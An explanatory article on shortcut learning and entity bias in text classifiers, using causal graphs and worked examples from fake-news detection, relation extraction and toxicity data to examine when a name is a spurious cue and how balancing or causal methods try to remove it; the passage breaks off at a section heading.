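# Shortcut learning and entity bias in text classifiers, and the causal methods proposed to remove them

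## What shortcuts, distribution shift and causal graphs are

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "real" or "fake" to a news story. Developers build one by collecting texts with known labels and adjusting a model until its outputs match those labels. Shortcut learning occurs when the model matches them well using a rule that holds in the collected texts but fails elsewhere.

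A fake-news detector whose training stories include many true reports about one politician can score well by labelling every story that names him "real", whatever the story claims. *Generalizing to the Future* (Zhu, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) describes such a case on the Chinese platform Weibo, where 97% of the stories naming Donald Trump in 2010–2017 were real, against 33% in 2018. A detector that labelled every story naming him "real" would be wrong about roughly two thirds of the 2018 stories. Much of the work on removing such rules borrows from causal inference, the study of what would change if someone intervened in a system instead of only observing it.

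### From text to label

The text enters the model as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When there are two labels, the model's last step produces a single number, the logit, which can be any real number. If "fake" counts as 1 and "real" as 0, the sigmoid function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns a logit s into the probability that the story is fake. A logit of 0 gives 50%, a logit of 2 gives 88%, and a logit of −2 gives 12%. With more than two labels, the model computes one logit for each, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to one.

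Training needs a measure of error. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single story is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. A confident right answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), then picks the model f with the lowest average loss over all n training examples, where xᵢ is a text and yᵢ its label:

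f̂ = argmin over f of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, attribute the method's weakness to this formula, because nothing in it separates a robust feature from an accidental one. For example, in an invented training set of 200 stories, half name a senator and half name a mayor.

| | Names the senator | Names the mayor |
|---|---|---|
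| Real | 90 | 10 |
| Fake | 10 | 90 |

Suppose for now that the model can't learn anything from the other words. If it ignores the names, its best strategy is to predict a 50% chance of fake every time, which gives an average loss of 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If it instead predicts 10% for the senator and 90% for the mayor, which correspond to logits of about −2.2 and +2.2, the average loss drops to 0.33 and the accuracy rises to 90%, so minimising the loss trains the model to rely on the names.

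Real stories also contain other evidence, but unless that evidence already determines the label, the name still helps. It lowers the minimum achievable average loss by exactly the amount of information it adds about the label beyond the rest of the text. The learned rule can therefore use a name even when the text contains better evidence.

### Shortcuts and shifted data

The following year the coverage changes, and only 30 of 100 stories about the senator are real, while 70 of 100 about the mayor are. The same rule now has an accuracy of 30% and an average loss of 1.64, far worse than answering 50% every time.

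This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data people use it on. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, write it as P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_test(X, Y), where X is the text and Y is the label. The detector's in-distribution accuracy is 90%, and its out-of-distribution accuracy is 30%. The shortcut is the decision rule "senator means real, mayor means fake". The spurious cue is the feature the rule uses, here the name, which is correlated with the label in the training data but is not a reason for it.

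Entity bias is the part of a prediction that comes from which entity (a person, place, organisation or product) a text names, rather than from what the text says about it. A detector seldom relies on names alone. Suppose the wording of a story about the senator adds 1.5 to the logit for "fake" and his name subtracts 2.2. The total of −0.7 means a 33% chance of fake, so the detector labels the story real. With the wording alone, the chance would have been 82%. Deep networks do not combine words by simple addition, so in practice the two contributions are hard to separate, and separating them is a good part of the technical problem.

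In 180 of the 200 stories, called aligned examples, the name points to the correct label. In the other 20, called conflicting examples, it points to the wrong one. These are the fake stories about the senator and the real ones about the mayor. Each cell of the table is a group, a set of examples with the same label and the same value of the cue. The name rule gets every story right in two groups and every story wrong in the other two, so its average accuracy is 90% but its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

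An environment is a subset of the data in which the link between cue and label has its own strength. Environments are typically defined by year or source. Suppose the 100 stories about the senator come from two years, with 48 of 50 real in the first and 42 of 50 in the second. Standard training pools them into 90 of 100, which hides the sign that the link was already weakening.

The idea developed in research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of a standard test set correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had left patterns that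 hinted at the label, such as "not" or "nobody" in contradictions. The paper called these patterns annotation artifacts. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, independently found that classifiers given only the hypothesis did better than always choosing the most common label on six of ten datasets. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped these findings with similar ones about images under the name shortcut learning. Newer methods of writing data have not removed the artifacts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports them in examples written by language models, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) finds that negation words still predict contradictions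 in the older human-written set.

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on new examples of the same kind, but fails when the data change. An overfitted rule, by contrast, already fails on new examples of the same kind. They demonstrated a shortcut by training a small network on pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures of the same kind, but fell to random guessing once the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. A test set drawn at random from the original pictures could not have revealed this. Similarly, a detector that judges by the politician will look reliable as long as its test stories come from the same years as its training stories.

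### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram in which each variable is a point and each arrow stands for a possible influence. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) explain in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* that an arrow from one variable to another means only that the first may cause the second. Leaving out the arrow is a stronger claim, because it rules that influence out.

Zhu and colleagues model the news detector with a causal graph of three variables, the entities E, the text X and the label Y. Two paths lead from E to Y. On the path E → X → Y, the entities shape the story as a whole, which then determines the label. On the path E → Y, the entities affect the label directly.

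Such a graph is an assumption about the task, and the arrows can differ between tasks. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) contrasts two cases. The text of a product review influences how many readers vote it helpful, so the arrow runs from text to label. With a film reviewer's star rating, the arrow runs from label to text, because the reviewer forms an opinion first and that opinion shapes the text.

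A confounder is a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlated. If U is the confounder, the graph contains E ← U → Y. In the invented data, U could be the outlet. A news agency might publish 100 of the stories, all true and 90 of them about the senator, while a gossip site publishes the other 100, all false and 90 of them about the mayor. This would reproduce the table exactly, even though naming the senator does not make a story true. It would also explain the later reversal, which requires only a change in whom each outlet covers. Geirhos and colleagues describe a medical case with the same structure. A classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than at others.

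An intervention sets a variable from outside, whatever would normally have determined it. The notation is P(Y | do(E = e)), the probability of the label when someone makes the entity e. It differs from P(Y | E = e), the probability among stories in which the entity merely happens to be e. On the graph, as *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) sets out, intervening on a variable means deleting every arrow that points into it. Imagine that both outlets let a coin toss decide which politician each story covers. The agency's stories remain true and the gossip site's remain false, so half of the stories about the senator are now real:

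P(real | senator) = 0.9, but P(real | do(senator)) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5

The second figure is the share of stories about the senator that are real, averaged across outlets and weighted by each outlet's share of all stories. It gives the effect of the intervention only if nothing besides the outlet influences both the name and the label.

A counterfactual describes how one particular case would have turned out had something been different. Veitch and colleagues write X(z) for the text as it would have been had some factor Z taken the value z, with all else unchanged. If Z is the politician a news story is about, X(e) is the story about politician e, and X(e′) is the same story about another politician. A classifier f that ignores who appears in the story satisfies f(X(e)) = f(X(e′)) for every pair of entities, which Veitch and colleagues call counterfactual invariance. In one of their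 examples, a classifier that predicts star ratings violates this property by changing its prediction when "Hugh Grant" replaces "Adam Sandler" in a film review. Writing the second version of a text is harder than running the classifier on both versions, because nobody has observed the story that the reporter would have written about someone else.

A direct effect is the influence of one variable on another that does not pass through a third variable under study. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates it with employment law, where a court asks whether an employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". For a change of entity from e* to e, the natural direct effect is the average of

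Y(e, X(e*)) − Y(e*)

This effect is how much the outcome changes when the entity changes but the text stays as it was under the old entity. Applying this to news is somewhat awkward because the name is part of the text, so "keeping the text" has to mean keeping the other words. The effect also depends on which outcome Y stands for. Naming the senator may have no influence on whether a story is true but still have a large influence on the detector's output, and entity bias is the influence on the output.

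A direct effect is not a fault in itself, as Pearl's medical example shows. A contraceptive pill may promote blood clots directly but also reduce them by preventing pregnancies, which cause clots too. The direct effect is worth knowing because it holds across populations. In the news detector, however, it is the direct path from name to label that changes from year to year.

### Why the data alone cannot separate cause from correlate

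Suppose nobody recorded the outlets. The same 200 stories could then have a different explanation, in which the senator's press office gets most false reports about him corrected before they appear, while the mayor's staff feed reporters made-up stories. Here the choice of politician does affect whether a story is true. If a coin toss decided which politician each story was about, 90% of the stories about the senator would be real, compared with 50% under the first explanation. But the two explanations produce identical tables. The average loss depends only on the training examples, so every candidate model has the same loss under either explanation, and standard training returns the same detector.

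Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels: association, P(y | x); intervention, P(y | do(x)); and counterfactuals. Questions at one level cannot be answered using only information from a lower one, so passive observations cannot yield an interventional probability "regardless of how big the data". A more flexible network does not remove this limit. Feder and colleagues note that neural architectures do not distinguish between causes, effects and confounders, and that a feature can strongly predict the label without any direct causal relation to it.

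Recording the outlet would help, but only with an assumption about its role. Pearl works through a graph in which a third variable influences both the supposed cause and its effect, and the formula for the intervention follows from that graph. But because the graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, it is consistent with any pattern in the data, so no amount of data could show it to be wrong.

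As long as the outlets keep covering the same people, a correlate predicts the label as well as a cause does. The correlate becomes less reliable when the gossip site starts covering the senator. To know beforehand whether the link will hold, developers need something the pooled table lacks, either knowledge of how the stories came about or data from several environments. In the invented example, the fall from 48 real stories in 50 to 42 in 50 would have been a warning, but there would have been none if the name's link to the label had held steady through every training year. Grunenwald and colleagues state the corresponding condition for the method they study, which can discard a spurious cue only if the cue's link to the label varies between the training environments.

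## How names come to predict labels in training data

Zhu and colleagues list ten entities from their Weibo data and report what share of the stories naming each one were fake. They give separate figures for 2010–2017, the training years, and for 2018.

| Entity | Fake in 2010–2017 | Fake in 2018 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lionel Messi | 0% of 8 items | 89% of 95 items | +89 |
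| Donald Trump | 3% of 29 | 67% of 144 | +64 |
| McDonald's | 54% of 24 | 100% of 53 | +46 |
| Huawei | 0% of 21 | 23% of 43 | +23 |
| Apple | 62% of 66 | 74% of 86 | +12 |
| Beijing | 51% of 543 | 32% of 197 | −19 |
| Jack Ma | 57% of 28 | 30% of 10 | −27 |
| Hong Kong | 73% of 212 | 27% of 59 | −46 |
| Samsung | 65% of 54 | 11% of 9 | −54 |
| Nanjing | 69% of 158 | 8% of 51 | −61 |

The accuracy of the rule "Trump means real" falls from 97% to 33%, though the 97% is based on only 29 training items, of which the rule gets 28 right. The accuracy of "Messi means real" falls from 100% to 11%, and that of "Hong Kong means fake" from 73% to 27%. But McDonald's and Apple are more strongly associated with "fake" in 2018 than before.

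About 25% of all the training items are fake, and a name is informative to the extent that the percentage of fake items among those mentioning it differs from that overall rate. Beijing's 51% is informative even though it is close to an even split, because it is double the overall rate. Beijing also appears far more often than Trump. If names were the only evidence, using Beijing's percentage instead of the overall rate would reduce the total training loss about 16 times as much as using Trump's.

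Some of these links may be luck. If every item had a 25% chance of being fake, eight items about Messi would all be real about one time in ten. For Trump, at most one fake in 29 items would happen about once in 400 tries. That is harder to attribute to luck, although a dataset with thousands of names will contain some coincidences that unlikely. Luck can't explain the 2018 figure for Messi, where 89% of 95 items were fake.

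### Names tied to a dataset's date

Murayama, Wakamiya and Aramaki (2021), in *Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset*, call the problem diachronic bias, meaning bias that a dataset acquires from the period its news comes from. They looked for it in four datasets covering 2007 to 2020. For each two-word phrase w and label l they computed the local mutual information:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

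Here p(w, l) is the fraction of all phrase occurrences in the dataset that are occurrences of w in items labelled l. The logarithm is positive if w occurs with label l more often than phrases in general do, and the factor in front gives frequent phrases more weight. An invented dataset might have 100,000 phrase occurrences, half of them in fake items. A name that occurs 100 times, 98 of them in fake items, would score 0.00066. A name that occurs four times, always in fake items, would score only 0.00003.

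Names of people ranked high for the fake label in all four datasets. In fact-checked headlines from 2007–2015, 69% of the occurrences of "barack obama" were in fake items. In posts about Covid-19 from 2020, the figure was 98% for "donald trump" and 100% for "bill gates". Some names were associated with the real label, such as "john mccain" in the older headlines, but their scores were lower. In a small set of articles on the 2016 election, "donald trump" was the top phrase for fake articles, but 94% of the occurrences of "mr. trump" were in real ones. Perhaps "mr. trump" reflects the house style of established newspapers, in which case the cue is how a writer refers to him.

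Murayama and colleagues also trained classifiers based on BERT, a language model from 2018. One trained on the Covid posts labelled 96% of held-out posts from the same set correctly, while those trained on the three older datasets labelled 48% to 58% of the Covid posts correctly. But these datasets differ in topic as well as date. Within the fact-checked headlines, a classifier trained on those from 2012–2015 reached 64% accuracy on those from 2016–2018, compared with 68% for one trained and tested on a random split of those from 2007–2015. Time therefore probably accounts for a fairly small part of the larger drop on the Covid posts.

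Later datasets have the same weakness. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024) collected 75 misinformation datasets and tested many of them by training a simple classifier on only the 40 most frequent words. The classifier predicted the labels unrealistically well in twelve datasets. In one of them, TruthSeeker2023, nearly all tweets that mention a politician are labeled "false", and only those containing "Trump" have more varied labels.

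### Relations and toxic comments

Relation extraction is the task of deciding which relation, if any, a sentence expresses between two entities it mentions. "Mary gave birth to Jerry" expresses parenthood, and would with any other two names. In *Learning from Context or Names?*, Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020) gave BERT different parts of each sentence in TACRED, a relation extraction dataset of 106,264 examples. They measured success by F1, which combines the share of predicted relations that are right with the share of true relations found, and has a maximum of 1. BERT scored 0.683 with the whole sentence and 0.466 with only the two names. It scored 0.277 with only the entities' types, such as "person" or "date", so the names themselves carried a good deal of information about the label. But when the types replaced the names in the full sentence, BERT scored 0.686, so the names added nothing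 to the overall score once the model had the types and the rest of the sentence.

Associations between names and labels in training data have led models to make errors. "Washington" occurred in one model's training data only with the label for a person's state of residence, and the model gave that label to a sentence about a woman born in Washington state. "Bank of America Corp." occurred there only with "no relation", and the model missed the relation in a sentence reporting that the bank had acquired another company. *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the opposite error, in which a model predicted that a person lived in Switzerland although the sentence stated no relation between the two.

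Repetition makes links between names and labels easy to learn and hard to notice. Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023), in *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, found only 420 different subject names in TACRED's 15,509 test examples. One of those names, the company ShopperTrak, is the subject 270 times. In more than 70% of examples, a model predicted the correct relation from the names alone. He, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Relation Extraction*, then built test sets with new names of the same type that are of little use for predicting the relation. On TACRED, the F1 of LUKE, a 2020 model, fell from 0.71 to 0.44.

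In toxicity detection, the cue is usually the mention of a group of people. The task is to flag comments rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. Much of the research uses CivilComments, an archive of news-article comments from a platform that closed in 2017. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, had crowd workers rate 1.8 million of the comments for toxicity. For 450,000 of these, workers also marked which genders, sexual orientations, religions, ethnic groups or disabilities the comment refers to. At least ten people rated each comment, according to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), and its toxicity score is the share of raters who found it toxic.

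*Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) points out that an identity label means only that the comment mentions the group. The toxicity may have another target. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) counts a toxicity score of 0.5 or more as toxic and gives two examples that mention women. "Who would read a book by a woman" scores 0.83, while "Why would you assume that the nurses in this story were women?" scores 0.

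Toxic comments make up 8% of all the comments, 14% of those that mention women, 21% of those that mention transgender people and 28% of those that mention homosexual people. A rule that labelled every comment mentioning homosexual people as toxic would be wrong 72% of the time, but a classifier can still learn to treat the mention as weaker evidence of toxicity. In a model that adds up its evidence, the mention raises the logit by about 1.5, from about −2.4 (8%) to about −0.9 (28%). That is enough to move a comment whose other words suggest a 25% chance of toxicity up to 60%, above the usual 50% threshold.

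Many debiasing experiments use the version of the data in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift. This version keeps eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White) and takes its training and test comments from different articles. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes 16 groups, one for each combination of identity and label, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities.

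### Three ways a link arises

Grunenwald and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms that can tie a spurious cue to a label. All three can produce the same counts, but they involve different events in the world, and breaking the link requires a different change in each case.

**The label produces the cue (Y → E).** Someone who invents a story may put a famous person in it to attract readers. Suppose that 30% of invented stories and 5% of true ones are about a certain film star. In a dataset with equal numbers of each, 86% of the stories about her are invented. That figure would fall to 50% if inventors chose her only as often as honest reporters do. Experimenters can also create this structure deliberately. Grunenwald and colleagues used film reviews with actors' names inserted to match the label, Morgan Freeman for positive reviews and Adam Sandler for negative ones.

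**A hidden common cause produces both (E ← U → Y).** The outlet in the earlier example of the senator and the mayor was such a confounder. A news event can be one too, and Zhu and colleagues attribute the changes in their table to rapid shifts in the news environment. A football tournament, for instance, might bring more stories about Messi and more hoaxes about football. A dataset might contain 100 football stories, 80 of them fake, and 300 other stories, 30 of them fake. If half of the fake football stories, half of the real ones and none of the other stories name Messi, then 80% of the stories that name him are fake, compared with 20% of the rest. Among the football stories, 80% are fake whether or not they name him, so the link exists only when the topics are mixed.

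**Selection can make the entity predict the label (E → S ← Y).** The entity (E) and the label (Y) both influence whether an example enters the dataset (S). Veitch and colleagues give the example of a dataset that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, genre will predict the rating in the dataset even if it doesn't among films in general.

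News datasets can have the same problem because their fake and real items often come from different sources. According to *Yesterday's News* (2024), the fake items in Weibo15, another dataset from the Weibo platform, are ones that users had reported to its community management centre. Suppose there are 1,000 stories about a pop star and 1,000 about a minor official, and 20% of each set are fake. Users report half of the fakes about the star but only 5% of those about the official, and the researchers add a random tenth of the real stories. In the resulting dataset, about 56% of the stories about the star are fake, compared with 11% of those about the official.

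| | Fake items kept | Real items kept | Share fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop star | 100 | 80 | 56% |
| Official | 10 | 80 | 11% |

The star's name now predicts "fake", though it did not before the selection. If users had reported fakes about both people at the same rate, the share of fakes would have stayed equal for the two. The link arises only when selection depends on the name and the label together.

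Names can come to predict labels because of when the texts were written. If researchers collect fake stories from one year and real ones from another, any name that was in the news in only one of those years becomes a cue to the label. Thibault and colleagues tested for this problem by training a classifier on the date alone, or for tweets on the first three digits of the ID number, which encode the time of posting. The classifier predicted the labels well on Twitter15 and Twitter16, two collections of rumours. Most of the 75 datasets can't be checked this way because they don't include dates.

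When a name predicts a label because of how the training data were selected, the link can fail on the first day of use, since a detector on a live platform processes every story, not just those that users report. A link due to a common cause can last as long as the mix of topics or outlets stays the same. In Grunenwald and colleagues' experiments, training that penalises unstable features beat standard training on shifted data under all three mechanisms.

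Real datasets probably mix the mechanisms. For toxicity, Borkan and colleagues list three possible sources: the make-up of the online user pool, the selection of comments for labelling, and the biases of the people who label them. Labeller bias fits none of the three graphs. If raters mark harmless comments as toxic because they mention gay people, the arrow runs from the mention to the recorded label, E → Y. A classifier that repeats this mistake would then score better on test data labelled by the same raters.

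### Causal and anti-causal tasks

A task is causal if the text causes the label, as with helpfulness votes, and anti-causal if the label causes the text, as with star ratings. Grunenwald and colleagues treat sorting news articles by topic as causal, because an article's content determines whether it belongs under "Sports". They treat guessing a film's genre from a plot description as anti-causal, because the genre influences the description's vocabulary and style.

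In anti-causal tasks, a name's link to the label can change even if writers use the name exactly as before. Suppose "Paris" appears in 60% of romance descriptions and 20% of thriller descriptions. With equal numbers of each, a description that mentions Paris has a 75% chance of belonging to a romance. If thrillers become three times as common as romances, the chance drops to 50%. Grunenwald and colleagues therefore keep the proportions of the labels constant in their anti-causal experiments.

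Veitch and colleagues describe a further complication in anti-causal tasks. Suppose Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies but in bad films of other genres. Among reviews that mention him, a film's genre then predicts its rating, even if genre and rating are unrelated across all films. Genre and rating both influence the text, so selecting reviews by part of their text makes the two dependent.

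Fake news detection could be causal or anti-causal, depending on what the label records. Zhu and colleagues draw a graph in which the text determines the label, which fits if the label records a fact-checker's verdict on the text. If it records whether the writer made the story up, the task is anti-causal, because that decision came before the text. In that case, some of the changes in the Weibo table could come from the drop in the overall share of fakes, from 25% in the training years to 20% in 2018. But if fake and real stories had each kept naming Hong Kong as often as before, this drop would have lowered the share of fakes among stories naming Hong Kong only from 73% to about 68%. The observed share was 27%, so the rates at which fake and real stories in the dataset name Hong Kong must have changed as well.

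## When a name is a spurious cue and when it is evidence

Sometimes a name predicts a label for a good reason. Suppose a newspaper discovers that one of its reporters made up 80 of her 100 stories, while her colleagues made up 45 of their 900. An editor looking for more fabrications would start with her byline, and a classifier could reasonably use it too. The name of an actor who mostly makes comedies is good evidence that a film is a comedy, but poor evidence that a review of it is favourable.

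Standard training treats all these links alike, so researchers have to decide which ones are spurious, and they use different criteria. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) reviews 287 papers and finds that 44% treat a correlation as spurious if it does not hold on new data, 36% if it is irrelevant to the task, 28% if it is harmful and 18% if a person would not use it. Some papers combine several of these criteria. The byline is not spurious by the last criterion, because the editor uses it, but it would be spurious by the first if the reporter kept her job and stopped inventing stories.

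### Should any single word predict the label?

The strictest criterion comes from *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021), which argues that in a language-understanding task no single feature, such as the presence of one word, should carry any information about the label. With two labels, this means p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ. Even "amazing" violates the criterion in film reviews, because it usually accompanies praise. Negation or sarcasm can reverse its meaning, so a competent reader judges the combination of words.

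When the labels are not equally common, the corresponding requirement is that the label be independent of the feature. In the newspaper's archive, 80% of stories with the reporter's byline are fabricated, compared with 12.5% of all stories, so the byline counts as spurious.

Gardner and colleagues model how such links arise when people write examples for a dataset. A writer thinks of an example, and if it combines a certain word with label 0, discards it with probability r and thinks of another. Among the examples that contain the word, the share with label 1 is then 1/(2 − r). Discarding half of the unwanted combinations raises it from 50% to 67%, and collecting more data in the same way does not bring it back down. It only makes the link easier to detect with their test statistic,

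z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p̂ is the observed share of a label among n occurrences of the word and p₀ is the share expected without any link. If a word goes with one of two labels 52% of the time, z is 0.4 after 100 occurrences and 4 after 10,000.

In the Weibo training data, where 25% of items are fake, the z-statistic is about 14 for Beijing's link to "fake" and 2.7 for Trump's link to "real". Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words at once on a natural language inference dataset, which requires a z of about 5 to rule out coincidence. Only Beijing's link would pass that threshold, yet Trump's link changed far more in 2018. The test identifies links that are well supported in the training data, and these are not necessarily the links most likely to change later.

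Gardner and colleagues accept that the word "amazing" is useful if the only goal is to classify film reviews accurately. Their criterion is for testing whether a machine understands language. The newspaper wants to find fabricated stories, so the criterion gives it little reason to discard the byline.

### Informative features and invariant labels

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) distinguishes between two properties. A feature can be informative about the label, and the label can be invariant to the feature, meaning that changing the feature in a given text would not change the label. If diners like pizza and dislike sushi, 80% of the sentences about pizza might be positive, which makes the word "pizza" informative. But "the pizza was delicious" stays positive when "sushi" replaces "pizza", so the label is still invariant to that word.

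Conversely, a dataset can satisfy Gardner and colleagues' criterion even though the label depends on every word the criterion covers. Suppose half of the positive sentences say that a dish "was delicious" and half that it "wasn't disappointing", while half of the negative sentences say that it "was disappointing" and half that it "wasn't delicious". Neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts the label by itself, but changing either one reverses it.

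Eisenstein recommends removing the link between a feature and a label only when the feature is informative and the label is invariant to it. That would remove "pizza" but keep "delicious". In film reviews, it would also remove actors' names, since the sentiment should be invariant to the cast even if it is not independent of it. Classifiers do not always show this invariance. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) cites tests of Google's sentiment-analysis service in which named entities caused a failure rate of 20.8%.

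The byline is a harder case because whether to remove it depends on whether the intervention changes the printed name or the reporter. If the newspaper printed a colleague's name over a fabricated story, the story would still be fabricated, so the label is invariant and the byline should be removed. But the label might well have been different if a colleague had written the story, so the byline is evidence because it reveals who wrote it.

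An analyst has to decide which intervention matters. In invariance tests, as Feder and colleagues describe them, the analyst varies a property believed to be causally irrelevant to the label, so the result depends on that belief. Eisenstein's central claim is that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without such knowledge of the task.

### Necessary and sufficient features

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, replace the yes-or-no question with two probabilities. Let xᵢ be a feature, x₋ᵢ the rest of the text, and Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) the label the example would have had with that feature. The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) are

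PN = P( Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y = y )

PS = P( Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y ≠ y )

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that, in an example with both the feature and the label, replacing the feature would change the label. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that, in an example with neither, inserting the feature would produce the label. Each is averaged over texts to give a single value for the feature. Joshi and colleagues define spuriousness as 1 − PS. They admit that this is strict, because some context can override almost any word, and suggest that in practice a feature with high PS be treated as non-spurious.

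In "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", the director's name has a low probability of necessity (PN) and a low probability of sufficiency (PS) for the positive label, so a classifier should ignore it. The word "not" often has high PN and low PS. Removing it can stop a sentence from being a contradiction, but adding it to an arbitrary sentence need not create one, so a classifier needs to use "not" together with its context. Names can occasionally have high PN and low PS too. In "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", an example from Joshi and colleagues, the sentiment depends on which film the reviewer names.

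For the reporter, both probabilities depend on the intervention. We assume that editors assign stories without regard to how likely a story is to tempt anyone to make things up.

| Intervention | PN for "fabricated" | PS for "fabricated" |
|---|---|---|
| Print a different name over the finished story | 0% | 0% |
| Assign the story to a different reporter | 94–100% | 79–84% |

The second row follows from the two fabrication rates. Out of 100 assignments, the reporter would fabricate 80 stories and a colleague would fabricate 5. Of the reporter's 80, the colleague would have reported between 75 and 80 truthfully (94% to 100%), depending on how many of the colleague's 5 fabrications are among them. Of the 95 stories the colleague would report truthfully, the reporter would fabricate between 75 and 80 (79% to 84%).

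The ranges remain because nobody can observe both people carrying out the same assignment. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) notes that, in general, a causal model of this kind determines only a range for PN and PS. With text, developers can replace a word and ask people to label the new version, but Joshi and colleagues warn that this is expensive.

### The argument over balancing datasets

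A common remedy is to balance the dataset by adding, removing or reweighting examples until the cue no longer predicts the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing either leaves some spurious correlations or removes useful signal. They give a training set of four texts in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can still memorise the pairs, and if it learns that "very good" means positive, it will misread "not very good".

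Balancing the pairs as well would require as many negative as positive examples of "very good", and then nothing in this small dataset would predict the label. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest document leaves no signal. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing could remove all the spurious correlations and keep enough of the signal.

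Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that such a point would be desirable, because readers rely on default knowledge when a text leaves something out. Their example is the question of who is president of the United States. In 2022, the sensible answer without further context was Joe Biden, but for a text about 2019 it was Donald Trump. A dataset balanced against that association would prevent a model from learning the default. This default went out of date in January 2025. They acknowledge that such facts change, and suggest that a model might do better to abstain or ask for more information when the context is insufficient.

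The best reply to Schwartz and Stanovsky is that their argument works only against complete balancing, which few tasks require. Eisenstein's criterion limits balancing to the informative features to which the label is invariant. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves grant that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation. They also make an exception for social biases, which they see good reason to prevent a model from learning. That exception would cover the mention of a group in a toxic comment, even where the mention is informative.

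Joshi and colleagues' experiments support this selective approach. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, on natural language inference data with balanced labels. A model trained only on examples with an irrelevant feature, "!!" at the end of a sentence, did about as well on examples without it. Word overlap between the two sentences is often necessary to the label, and models trained on high-overlap examples did poorly on low-overlap ones despite the balancing. A director's name in a film review is more like the "!!" than like word overlap. But real names come with their own topics and vocabulary, unlike the "!!", which the experimenters added or deleted themselves.

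Some features deserve partial weight. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, discuss ratings such as "8/10" in film reviews. The rating can mislead a classifier when the rest of the review is negative, but it helps when the wording is ambiguous. Instead of removing the feature's influence, they estimate its true effect τ on the label and penalise the classifier for departing from it:

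(f(X, 1) − f(X, 0) − τ)²

Here f(X, 1) and f(X, 0) are the predictions for the same remaining text with and without the feature. Setting τ to zero removes the feature's influence entirely, which developers may want for fairness. τ is hard to estimate when a word rarely appears in some contexts, as "kill" rarely appears in accounts of happy events. The same problem would arise with a politician's name that appears only in stories about one scandal.

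Even selective balancing can leave bias in place. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, reweighted the training examples in three datasets to bring the labels closer to an even split for thousands of words. One of these words was "nobody", which in one dataset appeared in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other examples. Models trained on the reweighted data still showed strong evidence of bias towards the label that usually accompanied a word. The reweighting had also strengthened the links between two-word phrases and labels. The same problem can affect names. In the election articles described earlier, "donald trump" was associated with fake articles and "mr. trump" with real ones, so balancing "trump" alone could leave both phrases as cues.

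### Why a word's measured effect can shrink

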